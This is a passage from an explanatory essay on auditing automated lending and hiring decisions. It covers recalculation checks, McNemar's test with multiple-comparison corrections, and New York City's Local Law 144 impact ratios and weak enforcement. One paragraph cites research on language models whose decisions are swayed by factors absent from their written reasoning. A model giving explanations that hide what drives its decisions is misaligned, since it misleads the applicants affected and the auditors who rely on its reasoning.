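The auditor still has to check that the lender really uses the formula. To do this, the auditor can recalculate 59 randomly chosen decisions from the log, with the same arithmetic as before. If all 59 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the formula gives the wrong result in fewer than 5% of cases. A single mismatch is reason to ask what else affects the decision, such as an employee who overrides the score.

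Recalculating the formula's output provides more assurance than any other check here, but only about what the formula does. A reader may not realise that "distance to nearest branch" stands in for race. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people made larger errors when predicting the output of an eight-input formula than a two-input one, so a formula that is easy to recalculate may still be hard to understand.

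Researchers disagree about how much less accurate readable models are than complex ones, so an auditor should ask a lender that claims it needs a complex model to show the difference in accuracy on its own data.

### AI tools that run the tests

Software can automate most of the work of submitting hundreds of altered applications. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that sway a language model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning. The search covered hiring, university admissions and loan approval, with 2,500 synthetic applications for the loan task.

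A language model may change some answers by chance, so the tool uses McNemar's test, a statistical check that compares how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose changing the postcode changes 20 decisions, 17 from approval to refusal and 3 from refusal to approval. If postcode had no effect, the changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.26% of the time. But each extra factor the tool tests adds another chance of a false alarm. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors tested. With 20 factors, the threshold becomes 0.25%, and this result narrowly fails to meet it. An auditor who receives a list of suspicious factors should therefore ask how many the tool tried.

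The auditor then has to trust the tool. Part of its work is mechanical, and the auditor can verify it by resubmitting some of the altered files and recounting the results. Judging whether a paragraph acknowledges a factor is harder, as the disagreement between Young's graders showed. Chen and colleagues found that, on yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5's agreed much less. Newer models may well be better, and the auditor can check by judging 59 randomly drawn cases before seeing the tool's judgements. If all 59 match, the tool probably disagrees with the auditor less than 5% of the time.

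### Auditing outcomes in New York

An auditor could also ignore explanations and count who gets the job or the loan. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires such counts for automated hiring tools. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The main calculation is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, though Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular result.

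An audit that compares outcomes across groups can reveal a problem that doesn't appear in any of the explanations, but it can't show whether any explanation is true. For example, an employer could reject equal shares of male and female applicants and give everyone it rejected an invented reason.

Even the simple calculation can mislead. For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at the auditing firm Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 18 are men, 2% of women get interviews compared with 18% of men, a ratio of 0.11.

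Missing data can matter as much. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but 20 other applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the 116 audits they collected reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. Where they could calculate the possible range, 70% of the ratios might have been below 0.8 in the worst case. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% might have been below 0.8.

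The law allows test data when an employer has too little of its own, and some auditors used random numbers as scores instead of data from real applicants. Random scores are the same on average for every group, whatever the actual tool does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

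Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits in the first six months. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of them used applicant-tracking software. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation researchers call "null compliance".

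The city's checks didn't make up for this. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of enforcement. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

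Most of these failures had little to do with machine learning. Officials could have followed the workbook, and a clerk could have noticed a missing date or a ratio without applicant numbers. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the hiring tools where appropriate. At a demonstration, an inspector could ask the employer to change one line of a résumé and run the tool again.
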